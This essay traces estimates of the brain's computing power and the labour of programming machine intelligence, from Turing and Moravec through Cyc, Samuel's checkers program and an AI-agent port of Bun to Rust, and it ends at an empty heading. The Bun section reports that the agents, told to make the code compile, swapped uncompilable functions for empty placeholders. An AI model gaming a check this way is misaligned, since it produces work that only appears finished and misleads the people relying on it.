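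Moravec's figure for the brain is a hundred times his estimate of 1976. He supported it with the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures would be consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec only called it plausible.

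The first two steps rest on working programs, but the third is much less secure. Moravec gave the retina an area of less than a square centimetre, although anatomists measure about eleven. With the correct area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS. In a later version, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he compared weights instead. He counted only 0.02 gram of processing circuitry in the retina and found the brain 75,000 times heavier.

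Other ways of scaling from the retina to the brain give different answers. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), published alongside the paper, contains comments from several contributors. One of them, the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg, suggested comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The retina has 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but his ratio implies a smaller one, between 1 and 10 million MIPS. He also estimated the brain's computing power from the structure of the cortex, its folded outer layer. He assumed 10^8 groups of about a hundred cells, 10^14 connections between the groups, 100 signals a second on each connection and one instruction per signal, which gives 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times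 Moravec's figure.

Moravec defended using volume to estimate the brain's computing power, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, since both options take the same materials and energy. He rejected counting signals because what matters is the result of a computation, "not the fuss in doing it". This is a good reply, and Turing could have used it against the count of 10^10 cells. But it also makes Moravec's own method harder to trust, because nobody knows whether a cubic centimetre of cortex produces as much useful computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec admitted that the retina might be better or worse than the average.

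In the same paper, Moravec observed that computers throughout their history had roughly one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, so a machine could go through all its memory in about a second. Designers kept to this ratio because customers found slower machines irritating. By this rule, Turing's 125 megabytes would require 125 MIPS, nearly 8,000 times the speed of the IBM 701.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

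Moravec's 1998 paper also gave historical evidence. According to the paper, the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had the largest machines of the day. Later, as funding tightened and the number of groups grew, they used medium-sized machines such as the PDP-10, and then cheap workstations. By 1990 researchers had spent whole careers working with 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared with the mental power of an insect. After that the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work.

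In robot vision, for example, he said a program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. Reading machines running at about 10 MIPS relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while those above 100 MIPS learned typefaces from examples. Extra speed therefore changed how people made the programs, because the machine could do some of the programmer's work.

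Hanson, an economist, doubted that this history proved much. Moravec had chosen fields such as vision, speech and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers had gone into fields they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and progress there might not follow the speed of computers. He also asked why, if speed was the limit, it wouldn't make sense to fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

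Moravec answered that the field had caused some of the shortage itself, because McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more power was unnecessary. But he thought the main reason was money. He also admitted that in an extreme case, such as a few researchers being given a hundred trillion operations a second overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. In his own experience, more hardware did not always provide useful speed. He spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors took so long to pass data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

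Hanson was right that the history does not cover fields short of knowledge, such as open-ended conversation. Moravec thought the difference was smaller than it looked. He believed that the founders had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get intelligence by imitating only conscious thought, when most thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second. His view later gained converts, including a machine-vision researcher quoted in New Savanna (2026). The researcher's hand-designed methods lost in 2021 to a simple system with far more training compute, and the researcher then found the argument in Moravec's 1976 essay.

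### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough survey of estimates of the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the American foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He drew on conversations with neuroscientists and compared four methods of making the estimate.

The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal. With allowances for the rest of the cell, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs a second. The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up its computing needs to the whole brain. The limit method relies on the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing a bit at body temperature takes a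 minimum amount of energy. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally, but Carlsmith did not reach a firm figure with it.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 per cent. He stressed that the software might be very hard to create, and that neuroscientists did not agree on how much computing power this would take.

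Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, so his figures cannot show the minimum a machine needs. If each signal at a synapse matters, copying the brain's work takes about as much calculation as the mechanistic method gives. A different program might manage with far less, as the 701 did with addition. Carlsmith's estimate therefore counts against plans to imitate the brain on a computer of 1950, but it does not refute the expectation that a better program could be found.

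### The founders who kept the old view

McCarthy still held this view in the twenty-first century. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that computers had already been fast enough thirty years earlier, but that people did not know how to program them. The computers of that time, when he had his exchange with Moravec, included the PDP-10, so he was treating about a million instructions a second as enough. Moravec's figure for the brain was a hundred million times higher.

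He labelled this as his own opinion and acknowledged that others thought faster machines necessary. He did not think parallel machines changed anything, since he believed many processors offered only speed. He based his confidence on the principle that whenever a computer needs a lot of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that do the job efficiently. He had in mind chess programs, which examined enormous numbers of positions that a human player never considers.

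The principle is a sensible guide for research, but it is not evidence of how fast a machine must be. A program that succeeds with little computation supports McCarthy, but if one needs a great deal, he can say that a more efficient one has yet to be found. Only a working program on a slow computer would establish his claim, and nobody had written one.

His view is harder to defend for sight. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec grants that the idea that machines had enough hardware but lacked the right concepts can seem plausible for reasoning, but he calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. By his retina figures, a PDP-10 receiving ten images a second, each of a million points, had one instruction for every ten points, so it could not have read most of them. No program could get round that, although one that ignored most of the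 picture might still do useful things.

Nobody has shown that a machine of 1976 was too slow to hold a typed conversation. Moravec's firmest evidence that computers were too slow comes from vision, and Turing had kept pictures out of his game. A person at a teleprinter types about six characters a second, so a PDP-10 could have executed more than 150,000 instructions for each character. The argument that it was still too slow is that human conversation seems to draw on the same large brain as everything else.

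Minsky came to share McCarthy's confidence. In Web of Stories' *My first encounter with a computer*, he recalls thinking that such a machine might someday be fast enough to simulate what interested him. By the mid-1990s he thought computers had become fast enough. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he says that they are now "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", provided that people describe the minds clearly enough for programmers to program them. He also repeated Turing's argument with a larger number. Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky* reprints a passage in which he observes that events happen millions of times faster in computer chips than in brain cells, and infers that people could build minds that think a million times faster than we do. Like Turing, he compares individual components, so the same objection from parallelism applies.

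Hardware hardly comes up in Minsky's later interviews. He told *Discover* magazine that with five good programmers he could probably build the thinking machine described in his book *The Emotion Machine* in three to five years. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, recorded in November 2010, he said that an intelligent machine needs a good architecture, with twenty or thirty methods for different kinds of problem and a manager that chooses between them. He did not build the machine, so his remarks are good evidence of what he believed but very little evidence of how much computing speed it would need.

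### Low estimates today

In the 1998 commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen argued that the founders' claim had just become true. Deep Blue owed its speed to 256 special chips, and he guessed that a $20 programmable chip could do the work of each one. For less than $6,000 plus a good desktop computer, anyone could have the same 3 million MIPS and reprogram it for other jobs. If so, human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming. The argument is weakest on the reprogramming, because chess has a small calculation that a chip can repeat millions of times a second, and nobody knew of one that would work for conversation.

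The physicist Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, defends a low figure on different grounds. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated a chance of about 75 per cent that a single gaming computer of the time could run a human-level artificial mind at human speed. The graphics chip he had in mind performs about 83 trillion FLOP a second. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he suggested that one such chip might also be enough to train the system from scratch.

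Byrnes argues that estimates such as Carlsmith's mechanistic one tend to be too high, because simulating a device takes much more computation than doing what the device does. Adding two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take a vast amount of computing, but a computer can add them directly with a single instruction. He thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that a computer could run much more directly. Turing's second reply made the same argument with less support from neuroscience.

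| Estimate | Basis | Operations a second | Multiple of the IBM 701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 2007 | computers of the 1970s, well programmed | about 10^6 | 60 |
| Moravec, 1976 | a million PDP-10s | about 10^12 | 60 million |
| Sandberg's neuron ratio, 1998 | retina scaled by number of neurons | 10^12 to 10^13 | 60 to 600 million |
| Byrnes, 2023 | one gaming computer | about 8 × 10^13 | 5 billion |
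| Moravec, 1998 | retina scaled by volume | 10^14 | 6 billion |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 60 billion |
| Sandberg, 1998 | signals between groups of cells | 10^16 | 600 billion |

Apart from McCarthy's, the lowest of these figures is tens of millions of times the speed of the 701, and Byrnes's is five billion times its speed. Modern defenders of modest hardware are therefore much closer to Moravec's estimate than to Turing's. If Byrnes is right, the founders were wrong about the machines of the 1950s, but their description fits the computers on sale in 2023, which were fast enough for machine intelligence although nobody had yet written the program.

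## How long the program would take to write

Even a machine of the right size and speed would have needed someone to write its program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and from this he estimated that about sixty workers, "working steadily through the fifty years", might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

### Sixty workers for fifty years

The fifty years are those of Turing's forecast, which ran to the end of the century. His figures multiply out like this:

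60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing probably divided his storage figure of 10^9 bits by what one person could write in fifty years, which gives 55 workers, or roughly sixty. The calculation therefore assumes that people write every digit in the store, facts as well as instructions. Sixty people working for fifty years is 3,000 worker-years.

Turing wrote about a thousand bits of program a day, or fifty instructions, since an instruction on the Manchester machine took 20 bits. In eight-bit characters, a thousand bits is 125 characters, or about two lines of typing. A typist working at six characters a second could enter the whole 10^9 bits in about 5,800 hours, less than three working years. Nearly all the labour in the estimate therefore goes into deciding what to type, and the estimate assumes the rate Turing managed on problems he already understood.

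His condition that nothing go into the wastepaper basket means that every digit is right the first time and nobody changes their mind about the design. If the sixty workers threw away half of what they wrote, they would need a century. Turing also allowed no time for making sixty people's work fit together. On the other hand, 10^9 bits was the most he expected the machine to need. At the same pace, filling the 10^7 bits of storage that he thought engineers could already build would take only 27 worker-years, which a small laboratory could manage.

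Sixty programmers was also a plausible number. By 1955 United Aircraft employed 35 for its engineering calculations. But few employers would pay for a program that might be ready in fifty years, and Turing sensibly concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He went on to propose the child machine.

### What subroutines and compilers save

Programmers could write less by using the jump instruction, which lets a machine repeat a few lines. Turing compared it to a mother who puts up a notice in the hall telling her son to call at the cobbler's, instead of asking him every morning. Programmers could also write a stretch of instructions once, as a subroutine, and jump to it from any other part of the program.

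Subroutines save storage as well as labour, because the machine keeps only one copy of each. Whether they lower Turing's estimate of 3,000 worker-years depends on whether his 10^9 bits already excluded repeated material. If they didn't, the program would need fewer bits and fewer worker-years than he estimated. There is no way to tell, because he got the number by reducing estimates of the brain's capacity.

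Compilers, which translate a more compact and readable language into machine instructions, came later. IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957. If one line of such a language produces ten instructions, and a programmer writes as many lines a day as they once wrote instructions, Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day rises to ten thousand, and his 3,000 worker-years fall to 300.

That saving applies to procedures. The extra digits follow from the programmer's text and the compiler's rules, so they add no knowledge of the world. A compiler cannot work out from a short program when the Battle of Waterloo took place, or that people do not usually laugh at funerals. Somebody has to supply each fact or find it already written down. A typist could copy out an encyclopaedia fairly cheaply, and the machine could then print any article on request. But to answer questions sensibly, it would also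 need everything that the encyclopaedia leaves out because readers are expected to know it.

### Family life on Mars

The sixty-worker estimate treats programming as a large quantity of ordinary work. In his 1951 broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing compared it to something harder, writing a treatise on family life on Mars, a subject the writer knows nothing about. He led up to this comparison with two men writing their autobiographies, one of whom has had a much more eventful life. That man has to buy more paper and take more trouble over what to say, but he knows his subject.

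The estimate of 3,000 worker-years is for the autobiography. It assumes authors who know their subject and write at a steady pace, but people can't write steadily about a subject nobody knows.

People can hold a conversation but cannot explain how they do it, so programming conversation is less like writing an autobiography than it might seem. In the *Mind* article, Turing wrote that to make a machine copy a person who calculates, one should ask him how he does it and translate the answer into a table of instructions. This works for a clerk who follows a rule book, but Turing admitted in the same article that no set of rules could lay down what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one fails if both come on together.

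Turing argued that people might obey "laws of behaviour", natural laws that govern a body whether or not its owner can state them. He thought scientific observation was the only way to find such laws, but he offered his small, unpredictable program on the Manchester computer as evidence that a thousand years of observation might not be enough to predict even a simple machine. He used this example to answer critics who denied that such laws exist, since failing to find the laws would not show that there are none. It also means that a programmer cannot count on finding the rules of conversation by watching people talk.

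Turing did not think this made the task hopeless. He was inclined to believe that someone would find the program, and he took some comfort from the fact that most knowledge can go into books. But by 1951 he was telling listeners that researchers knew very little about how to do it and had hardly begun. The phrase "mainly one of programming" therefore covers unsolved scientific problems as well as the clerical work of writing the program.

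### Cyc

Cyc is the closest anyone has come to doing the programming work Turing estimated. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, an industrial research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down common sense by hand. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), he liked to tell people about a 1980s program that had diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles.

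In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a plan to overcome two weaknesses of the expert systems of the day, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow field. These systems failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and they took too much labour to build. The team thought earlier attempts to reduce the labour through machine learning or automatic programming had failed because they lacked a large stock of knowledge about the world.

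They worked from encyclopaedia articles. After entering the facts in an article, they went back through it for whatever the writer had left unsaid. The writer of a short article on coke, the fuel, assumes readers know that fuels store energy for later use, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. They were surprised that filling the gaps between sentences in most short articles took almost no such knowledge. Long articles and historical accounts were harder. McCarthy had given them a pair of sentences in which Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. To follow this, a program needs the information that Wellington was still alive, that he heard the news, that news of famous people travels, and that enemies take an interest in each other.

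Lenat and his colleagues estimated the labour much as Turing had. A one-volume desk encyclopaedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they expected each worker to enter a paragraph a day:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

They noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has nine times as many articles, each about five times as long. Writing it at the same rate would take 6,750 person-years. Half of it, the size Turing had in mind for his machine, would take about 3,400, which is close to his estimate of 3,000. The match is partly luck, because the editions differ and a paragraph of encyclopaedia holds far more than a thousand bits.

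The team planned for people to add a new item by finding a similar one, copying it and editing the copy. Eventually the program would suggest which item to copy and make some of the changes itself. Given the analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, for example, it could take a rule about infiltrating an enemy army and propose a medical version. The team wanted the slow part of the work to be "deciding what the knowledge is that ought to be entered", rather than entering it.

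They also predicted that the number of new common-sense entries needed per article would fall. An average article required dozens in 1985, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles, because the basic facts about the world would already be in place.

The estimates soon grew. In 1986 Lenat reportedly put the job at no fewer than 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. In a progress report, *CYC*, Lenat (1995) said the project had taken about 100 person-years and had some 10^5 concepts and 10^6 hand-written assertions, such as that people have to be awake to eat. He saw no quicker way, because a program needs common sense to read and so could not get its common sense by reading. For example, in "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" are the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated",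 they are the demonstrators. Lenat believed that a million hand-written assertions would be enough for the program to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s.

These figures allow a rough check on Turing's pace. A simple assertion consists of three items, two concepts and a relation between them. Choosing each item from 10^5 possibilities takes about 17 bits, so an assertion holds about 50 bits and a million assertions hold 5 × 10^7. Writing them in 100 person-years would require about 1,400 bits per person per day, compared with Turing's thousand.

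The team discarded a good deal of its work. At first it attached a numerical probability to each assertion, but it gave this up because dozens of people were inventing figures that then had to agree with one another. Its original notation could not easily express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, so it moved to a richer form of logic. It also found that almost everything it wrote was true only in some contexts. For example, you can see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. These problems arose because the team was still finding out what common sense consists of while trying to write it down.

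*Cyc*, an essay Liu presents as an obituary for the project, reports that it took a total of 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce 30 million rules. If each rule takes 50 bits, that is 1.5 × 10^9 bits. By this crude measure, Cyc filled a store of about the size Turing specified with about two-thirds of the labour he expected. The 50-bit figure could be several times too high or too low, and people may not have written all 30 million rules by hand. Even so, the comparison suggests that Turing's estimate of the amount of labour was sound.

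Cyc could do some useful things. In 1995 Lenat had prototypes that searched personnel records for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had once sat next to each other. But the company's staff still interviewed experts and read documents to prepare Cyc for each new customer. Lenat had expected the program to be learning from text by the mid-1990s, which should have spared them much of this work.

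Lenat's defenders and critics mostly agree about the effort he made but disagree about what it shows. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, credits Lenat with being the first person to try really hard to make the rule-based approach work. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. But in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he treated how to encode and use that knowledge as an open question, and he regarded Lenat's answer, statements of logic, as one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

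Liu thinks the project failed and that its secrecy and isolation made matters worse. According to the longer summary in *Obituary for Cyc*, quoted by Tsai (2025), the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc's builders did not enter it in public tests, so outsiders have little basis for judging it, but nobody has produced evidence that it has general intelligence.

Cyc is an imperfect test of the founders' belief. Lenat was not trying to win the imitation game, and one could argue that he needed another 30 million rules or a better notation. Still, his team put in roughly the amount of labour Turing had called for, which was the part of the problem Turing knew how to estimate. They had vastly larger and faster computers than Turing's, and they did not produce a machine with common sense. If programming was the obstacle, the difficulty was mostly in knowing what to write.

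### Half a million lines in eleven days

Writing programs has since become much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had written most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Copies of an AI model, up to 64 at a time, wrote the new one in eleven days at a cost of about $165,000.

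Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and turned the result into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage at about two days. None of the code worked at that point. Fixing circular dependencies between its parts then exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents went through file by file before starting on the tests.

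If a line averages thirty characters, the old program comes to about 1.3 × 10^8 bits. The agents therefore got through nearly 12 million bits a day, about 12,000 times Turing's pace, and at that rate they could write his 10^9 bits in under three months. Part of the difference is that modern programmers work faster than Turing did. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code could have done the job by hand in a year, each working more than a hundred times faster than Turing. By his estimate, the agents worked as fast as about a hundred such engineers.

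Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate for human engineers is his own. But the result has outside support. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it, so the new version was already in everyday use. Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

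Turing's estimate of the labour is therefore out of date for work of this kind. But the port does not test whether any person or machine knows what to write, because the agents were translating an existing program. The Zig program already specified what every part of the Rust program should do, and Sumner told the agents to change its behaviour as little as possible.

They also had an unusually good way of finding mistakes. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, TypeScript, the same tests worked on both versions. When one failed, an agent could usually see roughly where the program had gone wrong. The tests mattered because the agents sometimes took instructions too literally. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. He recognized the mistake because he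 knew what the functions were for.

A programmer writing a conversational machine by hand has no original to copy, and the imitation game is a very poor substitute for Bun's tests. An interrogator decides after five minutes which witness is the machine. The programmer learns from a correct guess that something gave the machine away, but not which of 10^9 digits to change. Faster writing would still help, because each failed attempt would waste less time. Translating Bun did not require AI agents to work out what to write, and whether they can do so is a question about automated research.

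## Teaching a machine instead of writing its program

Turing proposed that it would be quicker to program a child's mind and then educate it. He attributed an adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and other experience that doesn't count as education. The programmer of a child machine has to supply only the state at birth, instead of the results of all three, and the machine has to learn the rest.

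How much labour teaching saves depends on how much is there at birth. Turing presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He offered no evidence for this. The human genome has since provided a rough upper limit. It is about 3.1 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so it holds some 6 × 10^9 bits, six times the whole store Turing wanted. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of it, and that tenth has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. If a tenth of the preserved part concerns the brain, the child program would be 6 × 10^7 bits, or about 160 worker-years at Turing's thousand bits a day. That is far less than 3,000, but more than the "rather little mechanism" he presumed.

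Teaching also avoids the problem of the author who has to write about family life on Mars, because a teacher can recognise good answers without knowing how to write a program that produces them. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

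Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

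Turing assumed that the machine would take as much teaching as a child. If that means twenty years of one teacher's time, his 3,000 worker-years would cover 150 educations. But only two could be completed in succession within fifty years, so the experimenter could improve the design only once. The plan therefore needs machines that learn much faster than children, or tests that expose a bad design early. Both would depend on how much calculation learning takes, which Turing did not estimate.

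### Unorganised machines

Turing had already tried to teach a machine. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* he described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected largely at random. Each unit is on or off, and at every tick of a central clock the states of two other units determine its next state. In what he called the B-type, a teacher can also set each connection to carry or block signals. Turing believed that training could make a large enough B-type network do anything a universal machine with a given amount of storage can do. He also thought a newborn's cortex was some kind of unorganised machine.

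His experiment used a different design, the P-type, which responds to signals he called pleasure and pain. Most entries in its table of instructions are missing at the start. When the machine reaches a missing entry, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

Turing worked through the machine's steps on paper and turned it into a universal machine, but he found his method disappointing. He had run the machine under constant pain for thousands of steps, watching what it did, until he could identify its internal states well enough to fill in the table, which is not how anyone teaches a child. He had started on methods closer to ordinary education, but found the work too laborious by hand and hoped that electronic computers would make it feasible. This was presumably the experiment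 he mentioned in 1950, when he wrote that his teaching method had been "too unorthodox" for the result to count as a real success. A lack of computing power had therefore held up his work on learning two years before he wrote that machines were probably fast enough.

### How much a reward can carry

Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment, because each is a yes-or-no signal.

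Turing's example was "Casabianca", the recitation piece that begins "The boy stood on the burning deck". He imagined a child who has to discover the text by playing Twenty Questions and receives a blow for every "no". The poem has about 1,300 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, a child who asked perfect questions would need about 1,300 of them and would receive about 650 blows. A child who could not use the patterns of English would need nearly five questions per character and would receive about 3,000 blows.

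The same sum for the whole of Turing's store, at one signal a second, is:

10^9 bits ÷ 1 bit a second = 10^9 seconds ≈ 32 years

If the pupil sleeps eight hours a night it takes 48 years, nearly all the time Turing had allowed for the entire project.

He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some simple language, then do most of the teaching through orders. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication. One possible child machine would have a system of logic built in. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework. But such a machine needs a large stock of definitions and propositions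 before lessons begin, so it resembles Cyc more than a blank notebook.

A fast input channel removes the 32-year limit. At six minutes a reel, the tape units of an IBM 701 could have read 10^9 bits in about three hours. The machine would then have a library in its store, but working out how to use it would still take calculation.

Turing came closest to discussing this calculation when he described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He suggested searching at random, and gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example does not help him much, because the only such number is 81, which someone counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while someone guessing at random needs 149 tries on average. Turing argued that random search does better when there are many solutions, and he thought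 there were probably very many satisfactory ways to behave. He did not estimate how many forms of behaviour a machine would have to try before it found a satisfactory one.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, studied machine learning in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

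Samuel opened with nearly the same belief as the founders. He wrote that computers already had enough data-handling capacity and speed to use machine learning, but that people's knowledge of its basic principles was still rudimentary. Programmers therefore had to specify every method in minute detail, which was slow and costly. He expected that programs that learned from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort".

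Samuel called the computers of 1959 adequate only for the kind of program he chose to work on, which was designed to learn one particular thing and had to be reprogrammed for every new job. The other approach was to start with a randomly connected network, much like Turing's unorganised machines, and train it by reward and punishment until it could learn anything. Samuel thought this was a long way from practical use, because the networks that people could build or simulate were so much smaller than the nervous systems of animals. By his own account, the computers of 1959 were not adequate for a general-purpose child machine.

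A checkers program cannot examine every possible game. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40, and a machine considering three every nanosecond would need 10^21 centuries to get through them. His program looked ahead at least three moves, and up to twenty when captures were possible. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. Then it worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. He usually limited this to about 30 seconds a move on an IBM 704.

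### Learning by rote

Samuel's first method was to store positions from past games with the scores the program had computed for them. If the program looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from looking three moves further, it got the benefit of a six-move search while searching only three. It could then store the improved score for later use. To keep the list short, Samuel made the program delete positions it did not use again.

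After playing many games against itself and human opponents, and following the moves in checkers books, the program had about 53,000 positions on its tape. It played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice, "definitely not an expert".

Samuel estimated that rote learning would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve the middle game significantly. At an average of 3.8 words per position, that came to four million words, or about 145 million bits. He thought the method worked on a machine like the 704 only up to about a million words. He also expected collecting the positions to take too much machine time, and he concluded that rote learning alone could not produce master play on that computer. His opening statement that computers were adequate therefore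 did not hold for rote learning, one of his two methods.

### Learning by generalization

In the other method, the program changed the weights in its scoring formula instead of storing positions. It played both sides, as two players whom Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta used the same one for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula, in case the adjustments had led to a dead end.

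Alpha adjusted its scoring formula by comparing two scores. The program recorded the score of a position, then at its next turn looked ahead and calculated a new score. Looking ahead makes a score more reliable, so the program treated any difference as an error in the earlier one. If the earlier score was too low, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. The formula used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and a feature that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the back of the queue of unused ones.

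The method gets round much of Turing's limit on rewards. The result of a game provides only about one bit of information, but the program corrected itself about twenty times a game by comparing its own scores, without a teacher. It could do this because the rules of checkers already determine which moves are good, so the program could get the missing information by calculation. Samuel did have to tell it that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had told it the opposite, it would have become steadily better at giving its pieces away. He noted that without a fixed standard like this, the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board.

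In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor at first, but before the end some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. After Samuel had changed several details, a second series went more smoothly, with 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws in its first 28 games. Yet by then the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner of the board.

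The timings in Samuel's paper are enough to estimate the compute used in this training. A routine of 16 instructions took 408 microseconds, so the 704 executed about 39,000 instructions a second. Eight to ten hours of play therefore took between 1.1 and 1.4 billion instructions.

The programming took much less room. About 650 of the program's roughly 6,800 instructions were for learning by generalization. At Turing's rate of fifty instructions a day, they would take 13 days to write. But Turing's estimate assumed that no work would be discarded, and several of Samuel's early attempts at learning had failed because the program lacked proper direction. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he did his own programming and worked essentially alone. He continued the work, on and off, for more than two decades.

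In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that generalization learned faster than rote learning but soon reached a plateau, because people had drawn up the list of features. He had looked for a way to let the program invent its own features but found none that worked. He had also consulted some of the best players in the world, who were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". The program could learn the weights, but Samuel still had to choose the features, and neither he nor the experts could fully say which ones mattered.

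### The program's reputation

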